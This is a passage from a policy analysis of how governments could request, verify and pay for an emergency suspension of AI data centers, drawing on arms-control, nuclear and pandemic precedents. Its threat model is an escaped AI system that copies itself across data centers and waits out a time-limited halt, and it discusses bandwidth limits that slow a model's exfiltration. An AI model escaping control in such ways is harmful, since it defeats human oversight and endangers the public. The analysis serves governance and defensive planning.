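However, a full suspension is simpler to check than most proposed AI agreements. Much of the research on verification tries to establish what a working chip is doing, but inspectors checking a suspension need to know only whether the chip is on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that the vast majority of methods need years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Barnett describes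 it as a last resort to switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, because this gives up all the income from the machines, but a suspension involves that loss anyway.

The times below are rough estimates for a site that the checkers already know about.

| Method | What it detects | How fast it works | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether the site is drawing electricity from the grid | Minutes, if the utility shares its data | The site's size and daily pattern of use |
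| Heat readings | Whether the building and its cooling equipment are still warm | Hours, with sensors nearby or a satellite overhead | Roughly how hard the machines are working |
| Satellite images | Large sites, new construction, generators | Hours to days, depending on orbits and clouds | Little that a rival cannot already see |
| On-site observers | Whether the machines are off and unplugged | A day or more, unless observers already live nearby | Equipment, layout and possibly secrets |
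| Network records | Data entering and leaving the site | Minutes to hours, if carriers cooperate | Who the customers are and when they connect |
| Chip-based reporting | Roughly where each working chip is | Seconds, but few existing chips are secure enough | Location, and more if the chip reports its work |

Each method has a gap that another can fill. A power meter misses a site that runs on its own generators, but a heat reading would catch it. Network records would not reveal a system that computes without communicating. Chip-based reporting verifies a chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers in known places, so a chip that stops responding may be off or just disconnected. Barnett would require new chips to stop working unless they report, so a new chip that stopped reporting would be off unless someone had tampered with it.

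Finding a rival's undeclared sites is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the buildings. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

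Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, and that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000. Such a site, with about 0.5% of the world's chips, would give a rival only a small advantage during a short suspension, but it would have more than enough chips to run a copy of the dangerous system. Verification can therefore do more to ease a state's fear of falling behind than to show that the danger is over.

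Exemptions bring back the harder problem of telling what a working chip is doing. If each side leaves its hospitals' computing on, the other will want to know that nothing else is running there. One of the methods Scher and Thiergart consider most promising is to limit the data that a group of chips can exchange with the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not efficiently join other chips in training one. The limit would also slow a model's escape. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days.

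Military sites may stay entirely closed to inspectors. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), anticipates that armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist monitoring, so it would give inspectors only the information they need. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But they took years to negotiate the terms, and a host state might have only a day to do so.

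### Why checking may get harder

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Chips may spread to too many places for anyone to track, and governments that expect restrictions may stockpile chips in secret. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to estimates that Barnett cites. The smallest project that satellites can reliably find uses about 10,000 chips. A project that needs that many today would need about 3,300 in a year at the slow rate and about 170 at the fast one, so it would be hard to see from space in either case.

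In the two-state game, this makes a rival's promise to stop less believable, and x could fall below one half even if neither government becomes less honest. Barnett sees no reliable sign by which governments could know they had waited too long. The paper therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated, and tell one another where their major AI data centers are.

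Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper is about restraining AI for years, but governments should still be able to switch off known large sites for a few days long after they have lost track of the small ones. Some of the trends may also reverse. Barnett classes states' refusal of inspections as reversible, but the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo.

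### How players behaved in Intelligence Rising

The best-known evidence on whether people cooperate in an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, competing to build AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

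Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Governments that began negotiating near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay releasing their most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, and no team took it. Games went better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification.

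The evidence is weak, however. It consists mainly of the impressions of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, many of them less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitator's secret question may have suggested cheating to players, who risked no consequences outside the game if they cheated.

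The players were also competing for a prize, not responding to a system that had already escaped. In RAND's exercises, players faced a rogue AI and wanted to work with China against it. This difference fits the theory that a visible common danger turns a race into a trust dilemma, but the exercises differed in many other ways, and RAND's players never had to find out whether China would cooperate.

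## Measures that make a warning believable and a suspension safe

A requesting state can promise that its warning is true and that it will not exploit the halt, but a deceiver would promise the same. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that a state can reassure others by making a sacrifice large enough that only a trustworthy state would make it. In Kydd's theory, a trustworthy state is one that would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it.

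Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks from the Soviet armed forces without asking for anything in return. A government that hoped to overrun Western Europe would hardly have done that. Gorbachev needed several years and a series of such steps to win Western trust, but a state requesting a suspension may have only a day.

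### Gestures that a deceiver would not make

A state requesting a suspension can support its warning by first suspending comparable systems in its own data centers, if doing so costs enough to deter a liar. Suppose an honest state would gain $50 billion from the suspension it requests, because it fears the dangerous system, while a lying state would gain $20 billion from halting a rival. If suspending its own systems costs the requesting state $10 billion, either would do it, so the receiving state learns nothing about its honesty. At $30 billion only the honest state would go ahead, and at $60 billion neither would. Switching off one small site is therefore unconvincing. If the race is so close that a liar would gain more than an honest state, the receiving state cannot tell them apart this way.

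In the earlier example, suspected deceit raised a rival's false-warning rate from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowered the host state's credence in the warning from 0.33 to 0.14. If the requesting state suspended its own systems too, and this removed the suspicion, the host's credence would return to 0.33. The requesting state also could not pull ahead during the halt. If it is the only rival that matters, R falls to zero and the compliance threshold drops from 0.30 to about 0.23. But a government that is sincerely mistaken would be just as willing to suspend its own systems, so doing so does not rule out an honest error.

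A state that discloses secret evidence also risks losing its source. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Moscow did not at first admit it. Five days later, the United States played the UN Security Council recordings of the pilot's radio messages, which Japan had intercepted. The Soviet Union acknowledged the shooting the same day. The disclosure showed Soviet forces which of their conversations Japan could hear. It was also incomplete, and Washington soon had to issue a corrected transcript in which the pilot reported firing cannon bursts before the missiles. A host state should therefore ask for the raw records.

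The sender can also agree to pay a penalty if the warning proves false. Patell and Guest call this tying hands, because the state pays only if it breaks its word. If a liar would gain $20 billion and faced a 60% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed about $33 billion to deter it. An honest sender that put the danger at 60%, and faced the same chance of exposure if it was wrong, would expect to lose about $8 billion, which is worth paying to stop a serious threat. Less confident senders might stay silent, though, even when they were right. Limiting the penalty to fabricated evidence would protect senders that made honest mistakes, but somebody would have to prove the fabrication. Patell and Guest add that a sum that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that expects AI to make it far richer.

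### Outside reviewers and third states

Correcting honest mistakes requires independent specialists who can examine the evidence. In the base case, if their review cut the false-warning rate from 0.10 to 0.03, the host state's credence in a warning would rise from 0.33 to about 0.63, more than twice the threshold. Reviewers would also reject some true warnings. If they rejected three in ten of these, credence in a warning that passed would be 0.54, and the rejected true warnings would be harder to act on than if nobody had reviewed them.

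After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check its findings. The organisation collected its own samples, sent them to independent laboratories and confirmed the identity of the poison on 12 April, more than five weeks after the attack. It did not say who had made the poison, which was the main point in dispute.

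It is unclear who would review evidence about an AI system. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want a formal role in crises for national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, proposes starting with rapid-response teams among allies that already share intelligence, but these states need such teams least. The international network of safety institutes started in 2024 without China, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Specialists reviewing an American warning to China would have to be acceptable to both governments, perhaps with each able to strike names from a list of candidates.

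A third state can deliver the request or vouch for it. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, it sent Iran a message within hours through the Swiss embassy's encrypted fax. A messenger spares a leader from taking a call from an enemy, but does not make the message more credible. If the third state examined the evidence itself, its endorsement would give the host state more reason to believe the warning. If the host state expected the third state to endorse 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, an endorsement would raise the probability it assigned to a rival's warning being true from 0.14 to 0.40. The gain would be smaller if the third state saw only what the requesting state chose to show it.

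### Terms that limit the host state's risk

Delivering a warning privately makes it politically easier for a leader to comply, but also easier to conceal the warning. The requesting state could leave a sealed copy with a third state, which would publish it a year later. The leader would avoid embarrassment now but would still be blamed later for ignoring a warning that proved true. Adding a $40 billion penalty for refusing a warning that proves true to the earlier figures for a secret request lowers the threshold to 0.22.

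A time limit reduces the economic cost of a suspension and the fear that foreigners will decide when the machines restart. In the worked example, a broad halt costs $2.2 billion a day, and shortening it from nine days to one would lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.21, provided one day was enough to find the AI system. The order could expire automatically unless the host state renewed it. Because the system might wait for the order to expire, the host state's own engineers could renew a one-day halt for any machine they had not yet searched and let the others restart.

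The requesting state can also promise not to attack or enter the idle data centers. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site. States could list suspended data centers in the same way. However, a promise not to hack them is less reassuring, because hackers may leave few traces, whereas a missile strike is obvious.

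Patell and Guest contrast promises with what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make exploitation difficult or impossible. A host state creates one by keeping foreign inspectors and software out, and the requesting state can help by settling for indirect evidence, such as power readings. Patell and Guest also worry that a state's intentions may change with its leaders, but this risk matters less over nine days than over decades.

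| Measure | Reason for refusal that it addresses | What it leaves untouched | When states have to arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting state suspends first | Suspected deceit, fear of falling behind | Honest error, economic cost | During the emergency |
| Disclosure of secret evidence | Distrust of the sender's analysts, doubt about the danger | The sender's motives | During the emergency |
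| Penalty for a false warning | Suspected deceit | Honest error, if the penalty covers only fabrication | Beforehand |
| Outside technical review | Distrust after past intelligence failures | Economic cost, sovereignty | Beforehand |
| Request through a third state | Suspected deceit, reluctance to obey a rival | Economic cost | Beforehand, if the third state is to check evidence |
| Private delivery | Domestic political penalties | Doubt about the warning | During the emergency |
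| Narrow scope, time limit and expiry | Economic cost, fear of foreign control | Copies outside the suspended machines | Either |
| Promise not to attack or inspect | Fear of attack or spying during the halt | Doubt about the warning | Beforehand |

None of these measures removes the temptation to capture the system, which would require something like joint custody. The host state also still bears most of the economic cost unless others pay it.

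### Why states have to prepare before an emergency

Gathering proof takes time, and the system may spread too far in the meantime. If e halves every day, as in the earlier example, a one-day review doubles the threshold to 0.60, so a credence of 0.63 is still just enough, but a two-day review comes too late. To finish within a day, governments would have to prepare before anything went wrong by choosing the reviewers, clearing them to see secret material and agreeing on what a warning must contain. They could also agree that the host state would isolate suspect machines during the review.

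Governments can settle the terms of a suspension more easily while neither knows whether it will send or receive the first request. A leader who suspends AI infrastructure under an existing agreement can also say the country is keeping its own promise, which is easier to defend at home than obeying a foreign demand.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments in a crisis seldom invent new arrangements and more often activate old ones, and so recommend drafting agreements in advance. The main obligations would be fixed, and states could adapt other parts to the emergency. Their example is an American draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is weak evidence about emergencies, because the negotiators were under no pressure to finish within days. Chatham House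 also concedes that governments might not use a draft if they lacked the political will in a crisis.

The paper is more persuasive on domestic powers. It recommends that governments give themselves authority to restrict AI operations temporarily, with preset triggers and judicial limits, so that officials don't lose days arguing about who may act. But if the triggers are published, a deceiver would know what to fake. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. A suspension agreement could avoid that obstacle, because nobody needs to see the weights to establish that a machine is off.

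### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

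US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the two countries' first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treating the dialogue as part of trade talks may keep AI safety tied to the trade disputes that make Beijing suspicious of American warnings.

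Press accounts of the Washington summit later that week mention no signed agreement on AI, but both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In early October, Bessent was still calling the notification process a proposal and assuming Beijing would agree to it, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026).

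The dialogue Bessent described in a New York speech in November would include exchanges on testing models and communication about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over AI chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

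The American and Chinese governments have therefore agreed to open a line, but neither appears to have announced that it is working. Its stated purpose covers notices, not requests. If an American model copied itself to a Chinese data center, a notice from Washington would give Chinese officials much of what they needed to act. They would have reason to believe it, since a government seldom invents an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies, but nothing published would oblige them to act on it. The line does not appear to cover an American warning about a Chinese model in a Chinese data center, a warning Beijing would be more likely to distrust.

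MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with agreed limits left until the two sides have built some trust. Their caution is realistic, but it would postpone the rules that a suspension request depends on. Even when a secure line works, the other side may refuse the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing declined.

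### How other alarm systems have performed

The planned line resembles the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. States adopted the convention five months later. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such notices in 1985. This supports Chatham House's case for ready-made texts better than the Kigali Amendment does. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident whose radiation could endanger them and to answer their questions as far as practicable, but it does not require any state to shut down a reactor.

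The convention has not prevented denials. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson, Georg Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the ruthenium had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no other country acknowledged a release. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have had to notify anyone even if the scientists were right.

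WHO has better procedures for a disputed alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, it can ask a government about reports from other sources, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. A committee of experts advises WHO's director-general on whether an event is an international emergency, but the director-general decides. In July 2022, nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six favoured it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. The recommendations that follow a declaration expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

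WHO's recommendations are not binding, and many governments ignore them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other restrictions that it had not called for, according to the panel that assessed its response in 2015. Those restrictions mostly hurt other countries, whereas a suspension of AI infrastructure would hurt the state that ordered it. Self-interested governments would therefore probably do less than an AI emergency committee advised, rather than more. Such a committee could still use WHO's 24-hour reply, automatic expiry and a single official who decides when the experts are split.

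### The proposals of November 2026

Three proposals in November 2026 would create parts of such a system. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Including companies is valuable because they hold the logs that would confirm or refute a warning. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

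On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An independent body could review the evidence behind a warning. China favours the UN as the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The United States is the greater obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

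British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

Published accounts of the three proposals mention no procedure for asking a state to suspend AI infrastructure. The proposals could at least add a promise to answer any such request within 24 hours and to explain any refusal. Even a government that rejects global rules might accept that, because it could still refuse to suspend.

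## Paying a state to suspend

In the base case, a payment M of $20 billion from other states would cover the whole economic cost of a suspension and lower the compliance threshold from 0.30 to 0.20. A host state whose suspicion of the sender keeps its credence at 0.14 would still refuse unless the payment exceeded $31 billion.

The table shows roughly how much it would take to change the decision in several situations. All but the last come from earlier sections.

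| Host state's situation | Credence | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.33 | None |
| Sender makes slightly more errors (f = 0.12) | 0.29 | $1bn |
| Sender is a rival suspected of deceit | 0.14 | $31bn |
| The same, and the host fears spying or attack during the halt | 0.14 | $74bn |
| Host thought the danger very unlikely (p = 0.005) | 0.05 | $51bn |
| Base case, but a disaster would cost the host only $400bn | 0.33 | $47bn |

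Payment makes most sense in the last case, where the host state takes the warning seriously but most of the victims would live elsewhere. If a disaster would cost other countries $4 trillion, and they also put the danger at one in three, the suspension is worth about $1.33 trillion to them. They could pay $47 billion and still gain far more than they spent. If the host state is suspicious of the request or doesn't believe the warning, the payment has to be large enough to make up for the lack of trust, and it soon becomes expensive.

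The closest precedents for such a payment are nuclear reactors that states closed at their neighbours' urging.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl plant kept producing electricity after one of its four reactors exploded in 1986. In 1992 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, announced a policy of helping to make older Soviet-designed reactors safer, and in 1994 it announced a plan for Ukraine's energy sector, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Chornobyl/G-7 Action Plan* (1995). On 20 December 1995, Ukraine, the G7 and the European Commission signed a memorandum on closing the plant. Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995) describes four years of complicated negotiations before the signing.

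The G-7 and Ukraine's *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* supported Ukraine's decision to close Chernobyl by 2000. It listed $498 million in committed grants and $1,809 million in loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies. The loans were for projects that would earn revenue, including completing two reactors at Rivne and Khmelnytskyi to replace the lost electricity, and the grants were for work that would not, such as decommissioning.

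Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved* reports that the total was only what donors had already agreed. A source close to the talks told the magazine that the wording was "deliberately ambiguous", so that both sides could claim victory.

Ukraine and the G7 were soon arguing about who owed what. In May 1998, the G7 urged Ukraine to close the Chernobyl plant without mentioning its own obligations, and Ukrainian officials ruled out closure without the promised aid (Jamestown Foundation's *Western Complacency on Chornobyl May Force Ukraine to Look East for Assistance*, 1998). Ukraine's outgoing environment minister said the country had received only $230 million of the $2 billion it needed. Nuclear Engineering International also quotes Russia's atomic energy minister as saying that one could see Ukraine's demands as "nuclear blackmail". In March 1999, President Leonid Kuchma complained that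 Ukraine had closed two reactors and received "only mere declarations" in return (India Environment Portal's *Ukraine says G7 not helping close Chernobyl*, 1999).

Some of the donors were reluctant to provide the money. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development hesitated to lend for the replacement reactors because it thought Ukraine already had surplus electricity and was using it inefficiently (Zaborsky 1999, *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation*). In Germany, the Green party attacked a plan to contribute $435 million, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder seemed to have given up on it (Kudrik 1999).

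Ukraine shut down the last reactor at Chernobyl on 15 December 2000. Eight days earlier, the EBRD had approved a $215 million loan for replacement reactors, with 35 conditions attached (Greenpeace, *EBRD Ignores Safety Concerns With Approval Of Chernobyl Replacement Reactors*, 2000). The European Commission had approved another $585 million (CBS News, *Chernobyl Shut Down For Good*). About a year later, Ukraine rejected the EBRD's terms, which included raising electricity prices by about 30%, and arranged for Russia to help finish the replacement reactors instead (Nuclear Engineering International). Ukraine had therefore closed the plant before it could be sure of the money.

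It is hard to say how much the promises contributed to Chernobyl's closure. Darst (2001) finds in *Smokestack Diplomacy* that Russia and other successor states of the Soviet Union generally agreed to tackle cross-border environmental problems only when others paid them. But by the end, Chernobyl supplied only about 5% of Ukraine's electricity, and faults kept interrupting its last reactor (Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Officials Practice Shutdown for Visiting VIPs*). Ukraine therefore gave up less by closing the plant in 2000 than it would have in 1992.

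### Reactors that countries closed to join the European Union

The European Union could offer membership, which was more valuable than cash. As a condition of joining, it required Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to close a total of eight Soviet-designed reactors, because upgrading them to Western safety standards seemed uneconomical. The sums below come from the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) and include money planned up to 2020.

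| Plant | Reactors | Year of closure | EU support, 1999–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | 2004, 2009 | €1,818m |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 4 | 2002 (two), 2006 (two) | €1,143m |
| Bohunice, Slovakia | 2 | 2006, 2008 | €849m |

Lithuania gave up the most. Ignalina had supplied up to 80% of its electricity, according to Wegmarshaus, in *Das Freie Litauen*. In July 2008, Lithuania's parliament called a referendum on keeping the second reactor open, fearing that electricity prices would double and dependence on Russia would grow (World Nuclear News' *Lithuania plans referendum on Ignalina closure*, 2008). Most of those who voted wanted to keep it open, but turnout fell just short of the required half. The European Commission refused to postpone the closure, as BNS's *Extention of Lithuanian N-plant's lifespan hanging by thread* reports, and Lithuania closed the reactor on time.

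In Bulgaria, opponents of the closures disputed that the reactors were dangerous. World Nuclear News' *Gas fires up nuclear in Europe* reports that, after extensive refits, the International Atomic Energy Agency and an association of nuclear operators found that the last two reactors due to close met international safety standards. A court ruled that the government had not sufficiently justified its decision to close them, but ministers kept their promise anyway (Nuclear Engineering International's *Supreme court annuls Kozloduy closure decision*). Bulgaria valued EU membership so highly that it did not need to be convinced of the danger. In the model, a large enough M can likewise outweigh a low credence.

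Slovakia nearly broke its promise. It shut its second reactor on 31 December 2008. Within two weeks, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine had cut its gas supply by 97%, and the government was preparing to restart the reactor (World Nuclear News, *Slovak nuclear plant to restart in days?*, 2009). Prime Minister Robert Fico acknowledged that this would damage the accession treaty but said, "We had to do it" (The Slovak Spectator, 2009). On 13 January he postponed the restart (AFP, *Slovakia postpones nuclear reactor restart*, 2009). Gas deliveries resumed a week later, and the reactor stayed off. A state that has accepted payment may therefore still switch its machines back on if doing without them becomes much harder than it expected.

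The auditors concluded that the EU's programmes for dismantling the plants "have not created the right incentives for timely and cost-effective decommissioning". Between 2010 and 2015 the estimated cost rose by 40%, to €5.7 billion, and since 2011 Lithuania's completion date had slipped by nine years, to 2038. The three states had no legal duty to contribute a fixed share, and Lithuania's own funds would cover less than 8% of its costs. Ignalina still employed 2,127 of its 3,517 staff in 2015, and the auditors saw a risk that the EU was paying for more workers than the dismantling needed. They recommended time limits and larger national contributions. These failures concern the dismantling, but all eight reactors did shut down.

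### Why these deals may not work in an emergency

Eight years passed between the G7's first announcement and the closure of Chernobyl. States can bargain over a reactor for years because the risk of an accident on any given day is tiny and the reactor stays where it is. If an AI system is spreading and e halves every day, each day of bargaining makes suspension less useful to the host state and raises the payment it would need. In the base case, the host needs no payment on the first day. It would need about $27 billion after one day and about $43 billion after two, when suspension would achieve only a quarter of what it would have on the first day.

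Ukraine could also hold out for better terms without making Chernobyl more dangerous. A host state that held out during an AI emergency might lose its chance to contain the system. That risk should discourage hard bargaining, but only if the host believes the warning. A sceptical government might hold out for as much money as it could get.

EU membership promised lasting access to a rich market, and the EU could withhold it for years. Nobody has an obvious equivalent to offer the United States or China. But a suspension is temporary, so a requesting state is asking for much less than the permanent closure of a power plant.

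### A share of the benefits

In the dispute over its bird flu samples, Indonesia wanted fairer access to the vaccines. Cash would not have settled the dispute, because sending a virus abroad cost the country almost nothing.

WHO's members responded in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs. A vaccine manufacturer that receives virus samples must also sign a contract with WHO. It can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserve that much for WHO at an affordable price.

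A host state without leading AI companies might have a similar complaint if it switched off its data centers to protect richer countries. Those countries could offer it discounted computing, the technical findings from the incident, or a place among the experts who review future warnings. Such promises are less reliable if they have to be kept during the next emergency. In 2021, for example, India held back exports of Covid-19 vaccine during a severe outbreak at home, although a scheme to supply poorer countries depended on those exports.

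### Paying farmers for culled poultry

Governments that kill poultry to stop bird flu often compensate farmers, partly to encourage them to report sick birds rather than hide or sell them. Guidance from the World Bank and other organisations in 2006 recommended paying at least half of a bird's market value and never more than its full value. Farmers have a reason to conceal the disease if the payment is too low, and may profit from an infection if it exceeds the market price.

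There is little direct evidence that compensation makes poultry farmers report disease sooner. Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm's *Animal Disease Incidence and Indemnity Eradication Programs* (2000) studied a long American campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. The authorities found more infected sheep when compensation was high relative to market prices. This suggests that farmers respond to money, but some may have reported more cases while others took less care to prevent them. Armin Elbers and colleagues (2010) asked Dutch pig farmers and vets why people might delay reporting swine fever. The reasons they gave included shame, distrust of the authorities and uncertainty about what would happen after a report, none of which a higher payment would remove.

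The details of these schemes may be more useful for designing payments to states than their average effect. Britain compensates farmers for healthy birds that officials cull but not for sick ones, so a farmer who reports early gets more. States could similarly reduce a host state's payment for each hour it delays a suspension. In December 2024, the US government began requiring commercial farms that had already had an outbreak to pass an audit of their disease precautions before receiving compensation for another.

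### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and the reprocessing plant that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange two reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the construction.

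North Korea stopped the plants within weeks, and international inspectors confirmed it. The payment came slowly, partly because members of the US Congress disliked the deal and were reluctant to fund the oil, which often arrived late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea took the delays as a sign that the United States did not intend to keep its promises, and many Americans suspected that North Korea was cheating.

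In October 2002, the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. Oil deliveries stopped within months. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The agreement halted plutonium production at the site for eight years, so paying for a freeze had some value. But North Korea had kept about 8,000 used fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium, and it could resume work soon after the deal collapsed. A host state that switched off its machines but kept a copy of the AI system would be in a similar position. The uranium programme suggests that late payment was only part of the problem, and that North Korea might have cheated even if the oil had always come on time.

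### Who pays, and when

The states that a suspension would protect should pay for it, but each would prefer that the others pay. Suppose ten states would each gain $10 billion from a suspension that takes $31 billion to secure. Together they would gain $100 billion, but no single state would find it worthwhile to pay the whole sum. They could avoid arguing during an emergency by agreeing on shares beforehand, perhaps in proportion to their economies.

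The requesting states would also have to set the money aside in advance. Ukraine and North Korea both depended on payments that foreign legislatures or banks had not yet approved. States could deposit the money with a development bank, which would release part of it as soon as power readings showed that the machines were off. The bank could hold back the rest until technicians confirmed that it was safe to restart. The host state would then have a reason to complete the suspension, and would not have to trust a rival to pay later.

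Nobody could calculate the host state's losses within hours, since even estimates of past outages differ widely. The parties could agree on a daily rate in advance and correct it afterwards. If a broad suspension costs the host $2.2 billion a day, a rate of $2 billion would leave it losing $200 million a day, which gives it a reason to end the halt when it safely can. At $2.5 billion, the host would earn $300 million from every extra day. The auditors' complaints about the EU's reactor programmes suggest that such an incentive can matter.

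The requesting state could instead pay only if the warning proves false. In the base case, a promise of $20 billion on those terms would lower the threshold to 0.22, nearly as far as an unconditional payment would. The suspicious host state would need about $37 billion instead of $31 billion, because it would get nothing if the warning were true. A requesting state that was 90% sure of the danger would expect to pay only $3.7 billion on average, while a state that lied would have to pay in full. But the host state controls much of the evidence. It could hide the AI system, report that it had found nothing and collect the money, so an independent body would have to decide whether the warning was false.

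### Cash or replacement computing

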